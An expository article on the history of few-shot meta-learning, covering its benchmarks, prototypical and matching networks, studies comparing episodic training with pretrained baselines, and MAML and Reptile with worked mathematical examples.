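# What became of few-shot meta-learning once large pretrained models arrived

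## Learning from a few examples: the problem, the benchmarks and two approaches

Few-shot meta-learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. It applies the broader idea of meta-learning, or "learning to learn", which is that training across many tasks should make a system better at learning the next. The branch was at its height from about 2016 to 2020, mostly in image recognition. In the same years, other researchers were training ever larger models on very broad data for no particular task, and those models also proved able to adapt to new tasks. Their use for few-shot learning is a well-documented case of a general method, using more computing power and data, moving into a specialised field. Such cases interest AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend,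 because some of their own methods may face the same competition.

### Why a network needed thousands of examples

A deep neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. To train an image classifier around 2015, engineers showed it photographs with their correct labels, measured its error, and used gradient descent to move each weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error. Formally, training searched for weights $\theta$ that minimise

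$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. This average stands in for the error on images outside the training set, which is what the engineers care about. With a million images it is a good stand-in. With five, countless settings of the weights bring the average to zero, many of them by latching on to something irrelevant such as the colour of the background, and most of these fail on the sixth image. That failure is overfitting.

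Estimates of how many examples were enough varied. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) estimated that acceptable performance took around 5,000 labelled examples per category. Warden (2017), in *How many images do you need to train a neural network?*, gave a practitioner's impression that training from scratch got harder once the count fell into the low hundreds. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, pointed out that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture in a book. They attributed the gap mainly to the way networks store what they learn, since it takes many small updates to encode each example in the weights. The usual remedies, such as adding altered copies of the training images, reduced overfitting but did not eliminate it.

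### The N-way K-shot task

Researchers measured progress with a standard test, the N-way K-shot task, in which a model has to tell N new classes apart after receiving K labelled examples of each.

A 5-way 1-shot task might use the classes giraffe, teapot, violin, tractor and mushroom, none of which appeared in the network's training data. The experimenter numbers the classes 1 to 5 at random and picks one photograph of each. These five labelled photographs are the support set. She then picks 15 other photographs of each class and withholds their labels; these 75 photographs are the query set. The network must assign each query photograph a number from 1 to 5. Random guessing gets 20% right, and a network that classifies 45 of the 75 correctly scores 60%. This complete task is one episode. The next episode uses five other classes with new random numbers, and the benchmark score is the average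 over hundreds of episodes.

Because the classes are numbered at random in each episode, "3" can mean violin in one episode and something else in the next. The weights therefore cannot store a fixed link between pictures and numbers, and the network has to get that link from the support set each time.

### Training for the test

Meta-learning turns this test into a training objective. In its general form:

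$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\phi_T,\, Q_T\big)\Big], \qquad \phi_T = A(\theta, S_T)$$

$T$ is one task, such as the episode above, and $p(T)$ is the distribution that tasks come from. $S_T$ and $Q_T$ are the task's support and query sets. $\theta$ stands for everything that carries over from task to task, usually the weights of a network. $A$ is the adaptation procedure: it takes $\theta$ and the support set and returns $\phi_T$, a version of the model fitted to this one task. $\mathcal{L}(\phi_T, Q_T)$ is that version's loss on the query set, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over tasks. The formula therefore asks for the $\theta$ from which adaptation works best on average. (The letters vary between authors. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write $\varphi$ for the shared part and $\theta$ for the adapted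 one.)

The computation has two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the model to one task. The outer loop measures the adapted model's loss, changes $\theta$ slightly, and draws more tasks. Tsoumplekas, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Complete Survey on Contemporary Methods, Emerging Paradigms and Hybrid Approaches* that this loss comes from examples the model did not adapt to. A $\theta$ that merely helps the model memorise its support set therefore scores badly.

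The methods differ in their choice of $A$. $A$ can average the embeddings of each class (prototypical networks), take a few steps of gradient descent from a trained starting point (MAML), apply a trained update rule (learned optimizers), or make a single pass through a network that takes the support set as input.

All of them rest on the assumption that training tasks and test tasks come from the same distribution, which Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues (2023) make explicit in *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning*. Minka and Picard had earlier described learning to learn, in *Learning How to Learn is Learning With Point Sets*, as ordinary learning in which each data point is a whole task. A meta-learner can therefore run short of tasks, just as an ordinary learner can run short of examples.

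### The other approach: pretrain once, then adapt

Pretraining means training a model on broad data before anyone has a particular task in mind. For images in this period, that usually meant training a classifier on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes with about 1,200 photographs each. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before classifying it. Images of similar things tend to get similar embeddings, and researchers hope this also holds for classes the network never trained on.

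There are several ways to use a pretrained network on a new task. The simplest is to give each query image the label of the support image with the nearest embedding. A linear probe goes a little further: it leaves the network frozen and fits a simple linear classifier to the embeddings, so that each class gets a weighted sum of the numbers and the highest sum wins. Fine-tuning continues to train the network's own weights on the new task. One step of it, in the notation above, is

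$$\phi_T \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, S_T)$$

where $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

This formula can serve as $A$, so a meta-learned model and a pretrained one may go through identical steps when a new task arrives. But meta-learning selects $\theta$ by how well the model does after adaptation, while pretraining selects $\theta$ by how well the model does on the original broad data. Any ease of adaptation in a pretrained model is a by-product.

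Warden thought that ten or twenty examples could teach a pretrained network a new class if the images resembled those it had trained on, but that X-rays or satellite photographs would need many more. Vinyals and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one example per class caused "massive overfitting", although it sometimes still improved the score. Vettoruzzo and colleagues cite a similar problem with a pretrained language model, which beat training from scratch but generalised poorly when the new dataset was very small.

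The two approaches overlapped from the start. In their largest experiment, on full ImageNet, Vinyals and colleagues began with the weights of Inception, a strong pretrained classifier, and then trained further on 5-way 1-shot tasks.

### Three benchmarks

Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Its creators released it in 2015 as a challenge in human-like concept learning. Classification was one of five tasks, which also included breaking a character into strokes and inventing new characters for an unfamiliar alphabet. The original classification test was 20-way and 1-shot, with all 20 characters from the same alphabet. People made errors on at most 4.5% of trials.

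Meta-learning researchers mostly ran an easier version. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes three changes: the characters in a task could come from different alphabets, training used 1,200 characters instead of 964, and rotated copies counted as new classes, which raised the total to 4,800. In the paper's comparison, prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier version and 13.7% on the original. The rate on the original test rose to about 30% when the training data shrank to five alphabets, which is closer to what a person might know. The creators' own program, which builds characters out of strokes and had drawing demonstrations to learn from, stayed near 4% with five alphabets. A high Omniglot score from these years is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

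Vinyals and colleagues built miniImageNet in 2016 to be both difficult and convenient to use. It has 60,000 colour photographs, 600 for each of 100 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels so that the whole set fits in a computer's memory. It is much harder than Omniglot. Matching images by raw pixels is 41.7% accurate on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks but only 23.0% accurate on miniImageNet, barely above chance. The usual split is 64 classes for training, 16 for validation (choosing settings) and 20 for the final test. The 64 training classes yield about 7.6 million different groups of five, but all of them draw on the same 64 kinds of object.

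By 2019 both benchmarks were becoming less useful for comparing methods. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) observed in *Meta-Dataset* that most recent methods scored very high on Omniglot and about the same as one another on miniImageNet, once the comparison allowed for model size. They also objected that every task had the same shape and that the test classes came from the same collection as the training classes. Their replacement combines ten image datasets: ImageNet, Omniglot, aircraft, birds, textures, quick sketches, fungi, flowers, traffic signs and MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Traffic signs and MSCOCO appear only in testing, so models are also tested on kinds of image they weren't trained on. Each episode uses one dataset. The number of classes varies, up to 50 in most cases, and so does the number of examples per class, with up to 500 support images in total. Some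 episodes are hardly few-shot, because the benchmark is also meant to test whether a method keeps improving with more examples.

### From 1987 to the revival

The idea is much older than the benchmarks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis in Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, "solving it, and improving the strategies employed to solve it", and should also work on improving how it makes those improvements. Schmidhuber conceded that the computers available to him were clearly too weak for this.

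Sebastian Thrun ran a more modest experiment in the mid-1990s. As Thrun, in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, reports, the task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after one image of each. Standard methods got about 60% of test images right, where guessing gets 50%. Three methods that could also learn from 100 images each of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a Coke can and a book reached about 75%. One of the three trained a network to place images of the same object close together and images of different objects far apart, which is recognisably an embedding. A fourth, which trained a single network on all the objects at once, managed only 62%. The advantage of experience shrank with more data: after 20 training examples, the best standard method reached 88.4% and the best method with transfer 90.8%. (Thrun's "support set" meant the data from the *other*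 tasks, nearly the reverse of today's usage.)

Jonathan Baxter worked on the theory in the same decade. The central result in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), a later online copy of his work, bounds how many tasks, and how many examples of each, a learner needs so that what works on those tasks will very probably work on new ones from the same environment. By 1998 the subject had its own book, *Learning to Learn*, with an introduction by Thrun and Pratt (1998).

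Research on the subject then slowed. A chart that Oriol Vinyals showed at a 2017 symposium, reproduced in Agrawal's university lecture *Meta-Learning*, groups nineteen works by type of method. Five date from 1987 to 2001, none from the next thirteen years, and fourteen from 2015 to 2017. Hoppmann and Scholz connect the resurgence with deep learning and the much larger datasets and computers that came with it. Levine (2018) reported in a talk that accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet had risen from 63% to 76% in about a year.

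### The bet

In June 2019 Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, two leading researchers in the field, gave a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning. On their opening slide, they credited broad generalisation to large, diverse data and large models, with OpenAI's language model GPT-2 among the examples. According to notes Abel took in the audience (*ICML 2019 Notes*, 2019), they then asked what to do when there is no large dataset, when we want a general-purpose system in the real world, or when the data has a long tail, with many rare cases that each appear only a few times. In their slides, they listed medical imaging, robotics, translation for rare languages and personalised education as areas where it is impractical to collect a large dataset for every task.

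In *Meta-Learning*, Finn and Levine (2019) proposed addressing this problem by learning across the data of many earlier tasks to "discover the structure among tasks". They illustrated the idea with a game in which the audience looked at a few paintings by two artists and then guessed which artist had painted a new one. They argued that people could do this because they had spent a lifetime looking at pictures, and that a machine would need an equivalent in the form of a prior, the expectations a learner brings to a task before it has any data.

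Finn reused the game in a later talk, *The Peculiar Optimization and Regularization Challenges in Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*, and listed the ways to give a machine such a prior. Engineers could build in the geometry of scenes, design image features by hand, or fine-tune from ImageNet features. In her caption, she linked greater success with "fewer human priors, more data-driven priors". So the proponents of meta-learning already listed pretraining as an option and counted it as progress. They were betting that one could go further by training the prior explicitly for learning quickly.

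Levine explained in his 2018 talk that meta-learning needs a distribution of tasks to train on. With too few tasks, the system overfits to those tasks, and specifying a good distribution is hard.

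## Episodic training and classification by class averages

Vinyals and colleagues (2016) trained their matching networks on episodes in the same form as the test episodes, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) kept the episodic training and simplified the classifier.

### How the two methods classify an image

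A matching network compares the query image with every support image. It gives each support image a weight that grows with its similarity to the query, and the probability of a class is the total weight of its images:

$$P(y=k \mid x)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} a(x,x_i), \qquad a(x,x_i)=\frac{e^{c(f(x),\,g(x_i))}}{\sum_j e^{c(f(x),\,g(x_j))}}$$

The network $f$ embeds the query and $g$ embeds the support images, though they can be the same network. The function $c$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The fraction is a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A fuller version also lets each image's embedding depend on the rest of the support set. This raised accuracy by about two points on miniImageNet but did not improve it on Omniglot.

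A prototypical network averages first. It represents each class $k$ by one point $c_k$, the mean embedding of the class's support images $S_k$, and applies the softmax to the negative squared distances between the query and these points:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f_\theta(x_i), \qquad P(y=k \mid x)=\frac{e^{-\|f_\theta(x)-c_k\|^2}}{\sum_{k'}e^{-\|f_\theta(x)-c_{k'}\|^2}}$$

The loss is $-\log P$ of the correct class, averaged over the query images. Gradient descent updates $\theta$, the weights of the embedding network, by backpropagating through the distances and the averages, and then the next episode begins. The inner loop consists only of taking averages, and no weights change between reading the support set and classifying the query.

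As an example, take an episode with two classes and embeddings of only two numbers. Class A's support images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0), and class B's have (0, 2) and (0, 4), so the averages are (2, 0) and (0, 3). A query image has the embedding (2, 1). Its squared distance is $0^2+1^2=1$ to A and $2^2+2^2=8$ to B, and therefore

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-8}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7}}\approx 0.999$$

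If the query really belongs to A, the loss is about 0.001 and the weights hardly change. If it belongs to B, the loss is about 7, and the update moves the query's embedding away from A's average and towards B's. (A matching network with plain cosine similarity would give A only 0.61 here. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the weights stay close together unless a multiplier stretches the similarities first.)

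Expanding the squared distance shows what kind of classifier this is:

$$-\|z-c_k\|^2=-\|z\|^2+2c_k^\top z-\|c_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. The rest is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding $z$, plus a constant. In the example, A scores $4\cdot 2-4=4$ and B scores $6\cdot 1-9=-3$, the same gap of 7. So a prototypical network classifies with a linear probe whose weights are computed from a formula instead of fitted. Any advantage over an ordinary linear probe has to come from the embedding, and therefore from the episodes used to train it.

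Early results suggested a large advantage. With the same small four-layer design, Snell and colleagues reported 49.4% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks and 68.2% on 5-shot tasks, against 43.6% and 55.3% for matching networks. Giving each query the label of its nearest neighbour in an ordinary classifier's embeddings scored 28.9% and 49.8%.

Two results already fitted the matching principle poorly. Snell and colleagues got their best scores on 5-way tests by training on 20-way or 30-way episodes, perhaps because harder episodes force finer distinctions. When Vinyals and colleagues removed all dogs from ImageNet's training classes and then tested on dog breeds, their matching network scored 58.8%, slightly below the 59.8% of the ordinary classifier it had started from. On randomly chosen new classes, the matching network had scored 93.2% and the classifier 87.6%. Vinyals and colleagues suspected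 that random training episodes had been too easy because they rarely required the network to tell similar classes apart, and suggested sampling episodes from closely related classes.

### A stronger baseline

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tested whether episodes were necessary by comparing episodic training with pretraining an ordinary classifier on all the training classes at once and reusing its embeddings. Most of these comparisons trained both methods on the same few dozen or few hundred classes, so they tested the training objective rather than the benefit of more data.

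In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) re-ran four meta-learning methods and two ordinary baselines with the same networks and optimiser. They found that earlier papers had underestimated the linear-probe baseline. Its published 5-shot score on miniImageNet was 51.0%, but their version reached 54.5%, and 62.5% once they added the usual cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the training images, close to the 64.2% they measured for prototypical networks.

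Larger networks closed the remaining gap. With an 18-layer network, the baseline scored 74.3% on the same test, prototypical networks 73.7% and matching networks 68.9%. But both episodic methods beat the baseline on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, where the training and test classes are much more alike. They scored about 73% on 1-shot tasks, compared with 65.5% for the baseline.

They then trained on miniImageNet and tested on the birds. The baseline scored highest at 65.6%, compared with 62.0% for prototypical networks and 53.1% for matching networks. Fitting a new linear classifier to the matching network's frozen embeddings improved its score considerably, so the way it used the support set was part of the problem.

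This study put episodic training at a disadvantage by using 5-way episodes throughout, for consistency, although Snell and colleagues had recommended more classes. That choice lowered the accuracy of prototypical networks by about three points on 1-shot tasks with the small network.

In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the most direct case against episodes. They merged all the training tasks into one large classification problem, trained a 12-layer network on it, froze the network, and fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to each new support set. On miniImageNet this matched MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learning method that trains its embedding in episodes for use with a linear classifier. On tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark that does not split related classes between training and test, its 1-shot accuracy was 69.7%, compared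 with 66.0% for MetaOptNet. Retraining the network to imitate its own predictions added two or three points on miniImageNet.

The details of the classifier had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, a nearest-neighbour rule scored 70.0%. Logistic regression on the same embeddings scored 78.3%, and scaling every embedding to length 1 raised this to 79.3%. A weak classifier could therefore make a good embedding score poorly, which helps explain the low early scores for ordinary training.

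Tian and colleagues also tested why merging the tasks helped. They trained one shared network with a separate output layer for each task, so that it never had to tell classes from different tasks apart. The 1-shot score fell from 62.0% to 58.5%. Few-shot benchmarks allow merging because their classes don't overlap, and the merged problem includes comparisons that no single small task does. Meta-learning problems without this property, such as learning to act in many different environments, can't be merged in the same way, so Tian and colleagues limited their conclusion to few-shot classification.

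Their result also held on Meta-Dataset, a ten-dataset benchmark meant to be harder to game. With training only on the benchmark's ImageNet classes, logistic regression averaged 68.0% accuracy. The best earlier results on each dataset, drawn from seven methods and several networks, averaged 60.9%. Logistic regression beat them on every dataset except the aircraft images.

In *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) added a new output layer, set its weights to the class averages of the support set, and then fine-tuned all the network's weights. On miniImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 56.2% to 57.7% with one example per class, but from 73.3% to 78.2% with five.

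Their larger 1-shot gain came from a second term in the loss, which uses the query images without their labels:

$$\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{x\in Q}H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$N_s$ and $N_q$ are the numbers of support and query images, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread over many classes. The second term therefore pushes the network towards confident answers on the images it is about to classify. This raised the 1-shot score to 65.7%, above MetaOptNet's 62.6%, but the comparison is uneven because MetaOptNet classified each query independently of the others. The method was also slow, taking 20.8 seconds per episode, compared with 0.07 for a prototypical network. Dhillon and colleagues offered it as a warning about the benchmarks rather than recommending it as the right way to do few-shot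 learning.

### Why episodes can hurt

There are two well-supported explanations for the weakness of episodic training. One is that it fits the network too closely to the training classes. *Meta-Baseline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained an ordinary classifier, switched to comparing images with class averages by cosine similarity, and then continued training on episodes. The extra stage raised accuracy on miniImageNet from 58.9% to 63.2% in the 1-shot test and from 77.8% to 79.3% in the 5-shot test. On tieredImageNet it added half a percentage point in the 1-shot test and nothing in the 5-shot test.

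They then measured performance on new photographs of the training classes separately from performance on new classes. During the episodic stage, performance on the training classes could keep rising while performance on new classes fell. The gap was wider when the network skipped ordinary training altogether. On 1-shot tasks, the purely episodic network scored 86.7% on the training classes and 58.5% on new ones. With ordinary training first, the scores were 86.4% and 63.3%.

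Training on episodes improved performance on episodes, as Vinyals and colleagues had intended, but the training and test tasks shared only their format. Their classes differed, and this mattered more. Chen, Liu and colleagues checked this by reshuffling tieredImageNet so that related classes fell on both sides of the split. With 64 training classes, the 1-shot gain from the episodic stage grew from 1.5 points to 4.2. This also explains why episodic methods did well on the bird images.

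The other explanation is that episodes waste possible comparisons between images. In *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, Laenen and Bertinetto (2020) counted the comparisons in one training step. The usual 5-shot setup for prototypical networks has 20 classes with 5 support and 15 query images each, or 400 images in all. These form 79,800 pairs, and the network could learn from each one whether two images belong to the same class. An episode compares only query images with support images, so it uses 30,000 of those pairs.

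To measure the cost, they compared both episodic methods with neighbourhood component analysis (NCA), an older technique that has no support or query set. It compares every image in a batch $B$ with every other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|z_i-z_j\|^2}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-\|z_i-z_j\|^2}}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$. NCA did better than every episode design they tried on the validation tasks. They then discarded a random share of the pairs from NCA's loss, and its accuracy fell to roughly that of episodic training with the same number of pairs. In other words, the way an episode selects its comparisons was about as useful as selecting them at random. Removing the division into support and query images, along with the averaging during training, recovered the lost accuracy.

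The following scores are for 12-layer networks on 5-way miniImageNet tasks. They come from studies whose training details differ, so differences of about a point between studies mean little.

| Training | Classifier at test time | 1-shot | 5-shot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, original design | Class averages | 59.8% | 75.4% | Laenen and Bertinetto |
| Episodes, tuned design | Class averages | 61.3% | 77.8% | Laenen and Bertinetto |
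| NCA, no episodes | Class averages | 62.6% | 78.3% | Laenen and Bertinetto |
| Ordinary classifier | Class averages | 58.9% | 77.8% | Chen, Liu and colleagues |
| Ordinary classifier, then episodes | Class averages | 63.2% | 79.3% | Chen, Liu and colleagues |
| Ordinary classifier | Logistic regression | 62.0% | 79.6% | Tian and colleagues |

Much of the gap in Laenen and Bertinetto's results comes from badly chosen episodes. When the episodes are well tuned, NCA leads by only about a point on 1-shot tasks and half a point on 5-shot tasks. Their argument also applies only to methods that compare embeddings directly. Methods such as MAML use the support and query sets for different purposes, updating weights on the first and measuring on the second whether the update worked.

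### Where episodic training kept an advantage

Shu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Omni-Training*, concluded that episodic training transfers better across tasks and pretraining better across domains, meaning kinds of image. They compared a prototypical network with an ordinary pretrained classifier, both on new classes from the training dataset and on other datasets. On new classes from miniImageNet, the two were about level with five examples per class. With one example, the prototypical network was ahead, and its lead was larger on a dataset of birds. When both were trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds, cars, places and plants, the ordinary classifier did better on all four.

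Averaging the predictions of the two models, or training one model on both objectives, gave small and inconsistent gains. Shu and colleagues therefore built a network with a separate branch for each objective and a shared branch between them. It outperformed models trained on either objective alone.

Other results support the distinction only in part. When Chen, Liu and colleagues trained on eight of Meta-Dataset's ten collections, a further stage of episodic training raised accuracy on Omniglot from 76.9% to 89.4% and on quick sketches from 62.7% to 74.5%. As Shu and colleagues would predict, it lowered accuracy by about ten points on traffic signs and on the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, the two collections left out of training. But accuracy also fell by seven points each on ImageNet, textures and flowers, all of which were in the training data.

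Episodic training can still help when the image type changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained small networks on Omniglot without its Latin letters and tested them on handwritten English letters and digits from another dataset. Prototypical networks beat the ordinary baseline by 70.4% to 63.9% with one example per class, but by only a point with five. The researchers attributed the result to overfitting, since they had not augmented the training images. A safer reading is that episodes help most when examples are very scarce and the new classes resemble the old ones, and that a change of image type usually, but not always, cancels the benefit.

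### The parts that outlasted the training method

The class-average classifier does not depend on episodic training. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* that the choices of training algorithm and adaptation algorithm can be "completely disentangled", so researchers can study and improve each separately. Class averages work on any reasonable embedding, with no settings to tune and no weights to update. They were also the best of the three simple classifiers that Laenen and Bertinetto tried on their non-episodic network.

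A more elaborate classifier adds less when the embedding is better. Dhillon and colleagues trained a network on 7,491 classes from the full ImageNet collection and tested it on thousands of rarer ones. Class averages reached 87.2% on 5-way 1-shot tasks, and fine-tuning with the unlabelled queries raised this to 89.0%, a difference within the margin of error. On 160-way 5-shot tasks, class averages scored 61.9% and fine-tuning lowered this to 60.1%. Snell and colleagues also tried computing the point that represents a class from a description instead of images, which allows a network to recognise a class without any example.

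The episode survived as a test format. Every critic of episodic training described here still measured success on hundreds or thousands of N-way K-shot episodes. Average accuracy doesn't show how much results vary between episodes. Dhillon and colleagues reported their 65.7% accuracy with a margin of 0.68 points over 1,000 episodes, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points across episodes. This spread matters to someone with a single small dataset, who faces only one episode. Dhillon and colleagues recommended publishing the spread and plotting accuracy against a measure of how hard each episode is for a standard pretrained network.

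## Learned starting weights and what adaptation added

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) adapts a model to a new task by changing its weights with ordinary gradient descent, whereas prototypical networks adapt without changing any weights. MAML learns starting weights for gradient descent that are shared across tasks. It is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that gradient descent can train. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) described the method as training a model to be easy to fine-tune, and applied it to curve fitting, image classification and simulated robots.

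### How MAML trains a starting point

One round of training has four steps:

1. Draw several tasks, each with a support set $S_T$ and a query set $Q_T$.
2. For each task, begin at the shared weights $\theta$ and take one or a few gradient steps on the support set. With one step, $\phi_T = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta, S_T)$.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights $\phi_T$ on the query set.
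4. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the sum of these query losses, discard the adapted weights, and draw new tasks.

The last step needs the derivative of the query loss with respect to the starting weights $\theta$, although the loss depends on them only through $\phi_T$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(\phi_T, Q_T) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 \mathcal{L}(\theta, S_T)\big)\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\phi_T, Q_T)$$

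The factor on the right is the ordinary gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights. The bracket describes how the adapted weights move when the starting weights move. Because $\theta$ appears inside a gradient in step 2, differentiating that step produces a second derivative, the Hessian $\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}$, which records how each component of the gradient changes with each weight. For a network with a million weights the Hessian has a trillion entries, but training needs only its product with a single vector, which costs one more backward pass through the network. Each further inner step adds another bracket, so MAML suits tasks that need only a few steps. (Researchers later reused this "gradient through a gradient" to train language models that update their weights as they read.)

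### Two cheaper versions

First-order MAML replaces the bracket with the identity matrix $I$. It computes the query gradient at the adapted weights and applies it directly to the starting weights. Finn and colleagues were surprised by how little this reduced accuracy. On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, full MAML scored 48.7% and the first-order version 48.1%, and on 5-shot tasks both scored about 63.1%. Dropping the second derivatives made the computation about a third faster. Accuracy may have changed so little because networks of this kind are almost linear over short distances, which makes their second derivatives small. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, however, the shortcut lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 89.4%.

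Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced, is simpler still. It takes several gradient steps on one task and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\phi_T - \theta)$$

It needs no second derivatives and no division into support and query sets. With a single inner step, Reptile is the same as joint training, which minimises the average loss over all tasks with no thought of adaptation. With more steps it differs, and Nichol and colleagues worked out how. For two small steps on two batches from the same task, the average updates are approximately

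$$g_{\text{MAML}} \approx G - 2\alpha C, \qquad g_{\text{first-order}} \approx G - \alpha C, \qquad g_{\text{Reptile}} \approx 2G - \alpha C$$

$G$ is the gradient that joint training would use. $C$ is half the gradient of the average dot product between the two batches' gradients. Training moves against $g$, so it lowers the average loss and raises that dot product. A learner with five examples needs a positive dot product, because then a step that helps on one batch also helps on the other.

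Reptile scored 50.0% and 66.0% on the two miniImageNet tests, slightly above MAML. It got both scores by classifying all the query images together, which let the network share statistics between them. When it classified each image separately, its accuracy fell by about three points.

By the same calculation, a term like $C$ appears whenever gradient descent takes several steps on related batches, as it does in ordinary pretraining. Nichol and colleagues therefore predicted that joint training followed by fine-tuning would remain a strong baseline for meta-learning.

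### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and there are two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,(\theta-1)^2$$

The best weight is 0 for task A and 1 for task B. The second derivative of the loss, or curvature, is 1 for A and 4 for B. The inner step size is 0.2, and each task uses the same loss for support and query.

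A gradient step on a task with curvature $k$ multiplies the distance to that task's best weight by $1-0.2k$. One step therefore covers 20% of the distance on A and 80% on B, and the summed loss after adaptation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8\,\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,\big(0.2\,(\theta-1)\big)^2 = 0.32\,\theta^2 + 0.08\,(\theta-1)^2$$

MAML minimises this sum and arrives at 0.2, close to A, because a step from there removes most of the error on B. Joint training minimises the loss before adaptation and arrives at 0.8, close to B, because an error of the same size adds more to the loss on B. First-order MAML leaves out one factor of $1-0.2k$, which gives the two tasks equal weight in this example, and arrives at 0.5.

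| Method | Weight on A : B | Starting point | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1 : 4 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.208 |
| First-order MAML | 0.8 : 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| MAML | 0.64 : 0.16 | 0.2 | 1.300 | 0.064 |

Of the three starting points, MAML's performs worst before adaptation and best after it. Reptile with one inner step settles at 0.8, as joint training does. With two steps it settles at about 0.73, and with very many steps it approaches 0.5, the midpoint between the two best weights.

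First-order MAML stays at 0.5 no matter how long it trains. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) proves more generally that full MAML can bring the gradient of its objective arbitrarily close to zero, while the first-order version cannot.

If the two curvatures were equal, every method would weight the tasks equally and pick 0.5, so the extra computation would gain nothing. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, extended this reasoning to linear regression with many tasks. They call a task hard if gradient descent is slow on it, as it is on A. MAML gains much over joint training only if some tasks are considerably harder than others (though not so flat that they hardly affect the loss), and if the hard tasks have similar solutions that lie far from those of the easy tasks.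 Given enough support examples, the ratio of the two methods' excess losses is roughly

$$\frac{\text{excess loss of joint training}}{\text{excess loss of MAML}} \approx 1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H}$$

where $R$ is the distance between the centres of the hard and easy solutions, and $r_H$ is the variance of the hard ones.

Collins and colleagues then tested the idea on Omniglot, where characters from the same alphabet are harder to tell apart. MAML's accuracy on hard new tasks was 81.2% when these tasks came from several alphabets, and 95.4% when it was trained only on Sanskrit and tested only on Bengali. Joint training stayed below 50% in both cases, but it was a weak baseline because it used the same five-way tasks without an inner loop, instead of training one classifier on all the characters.

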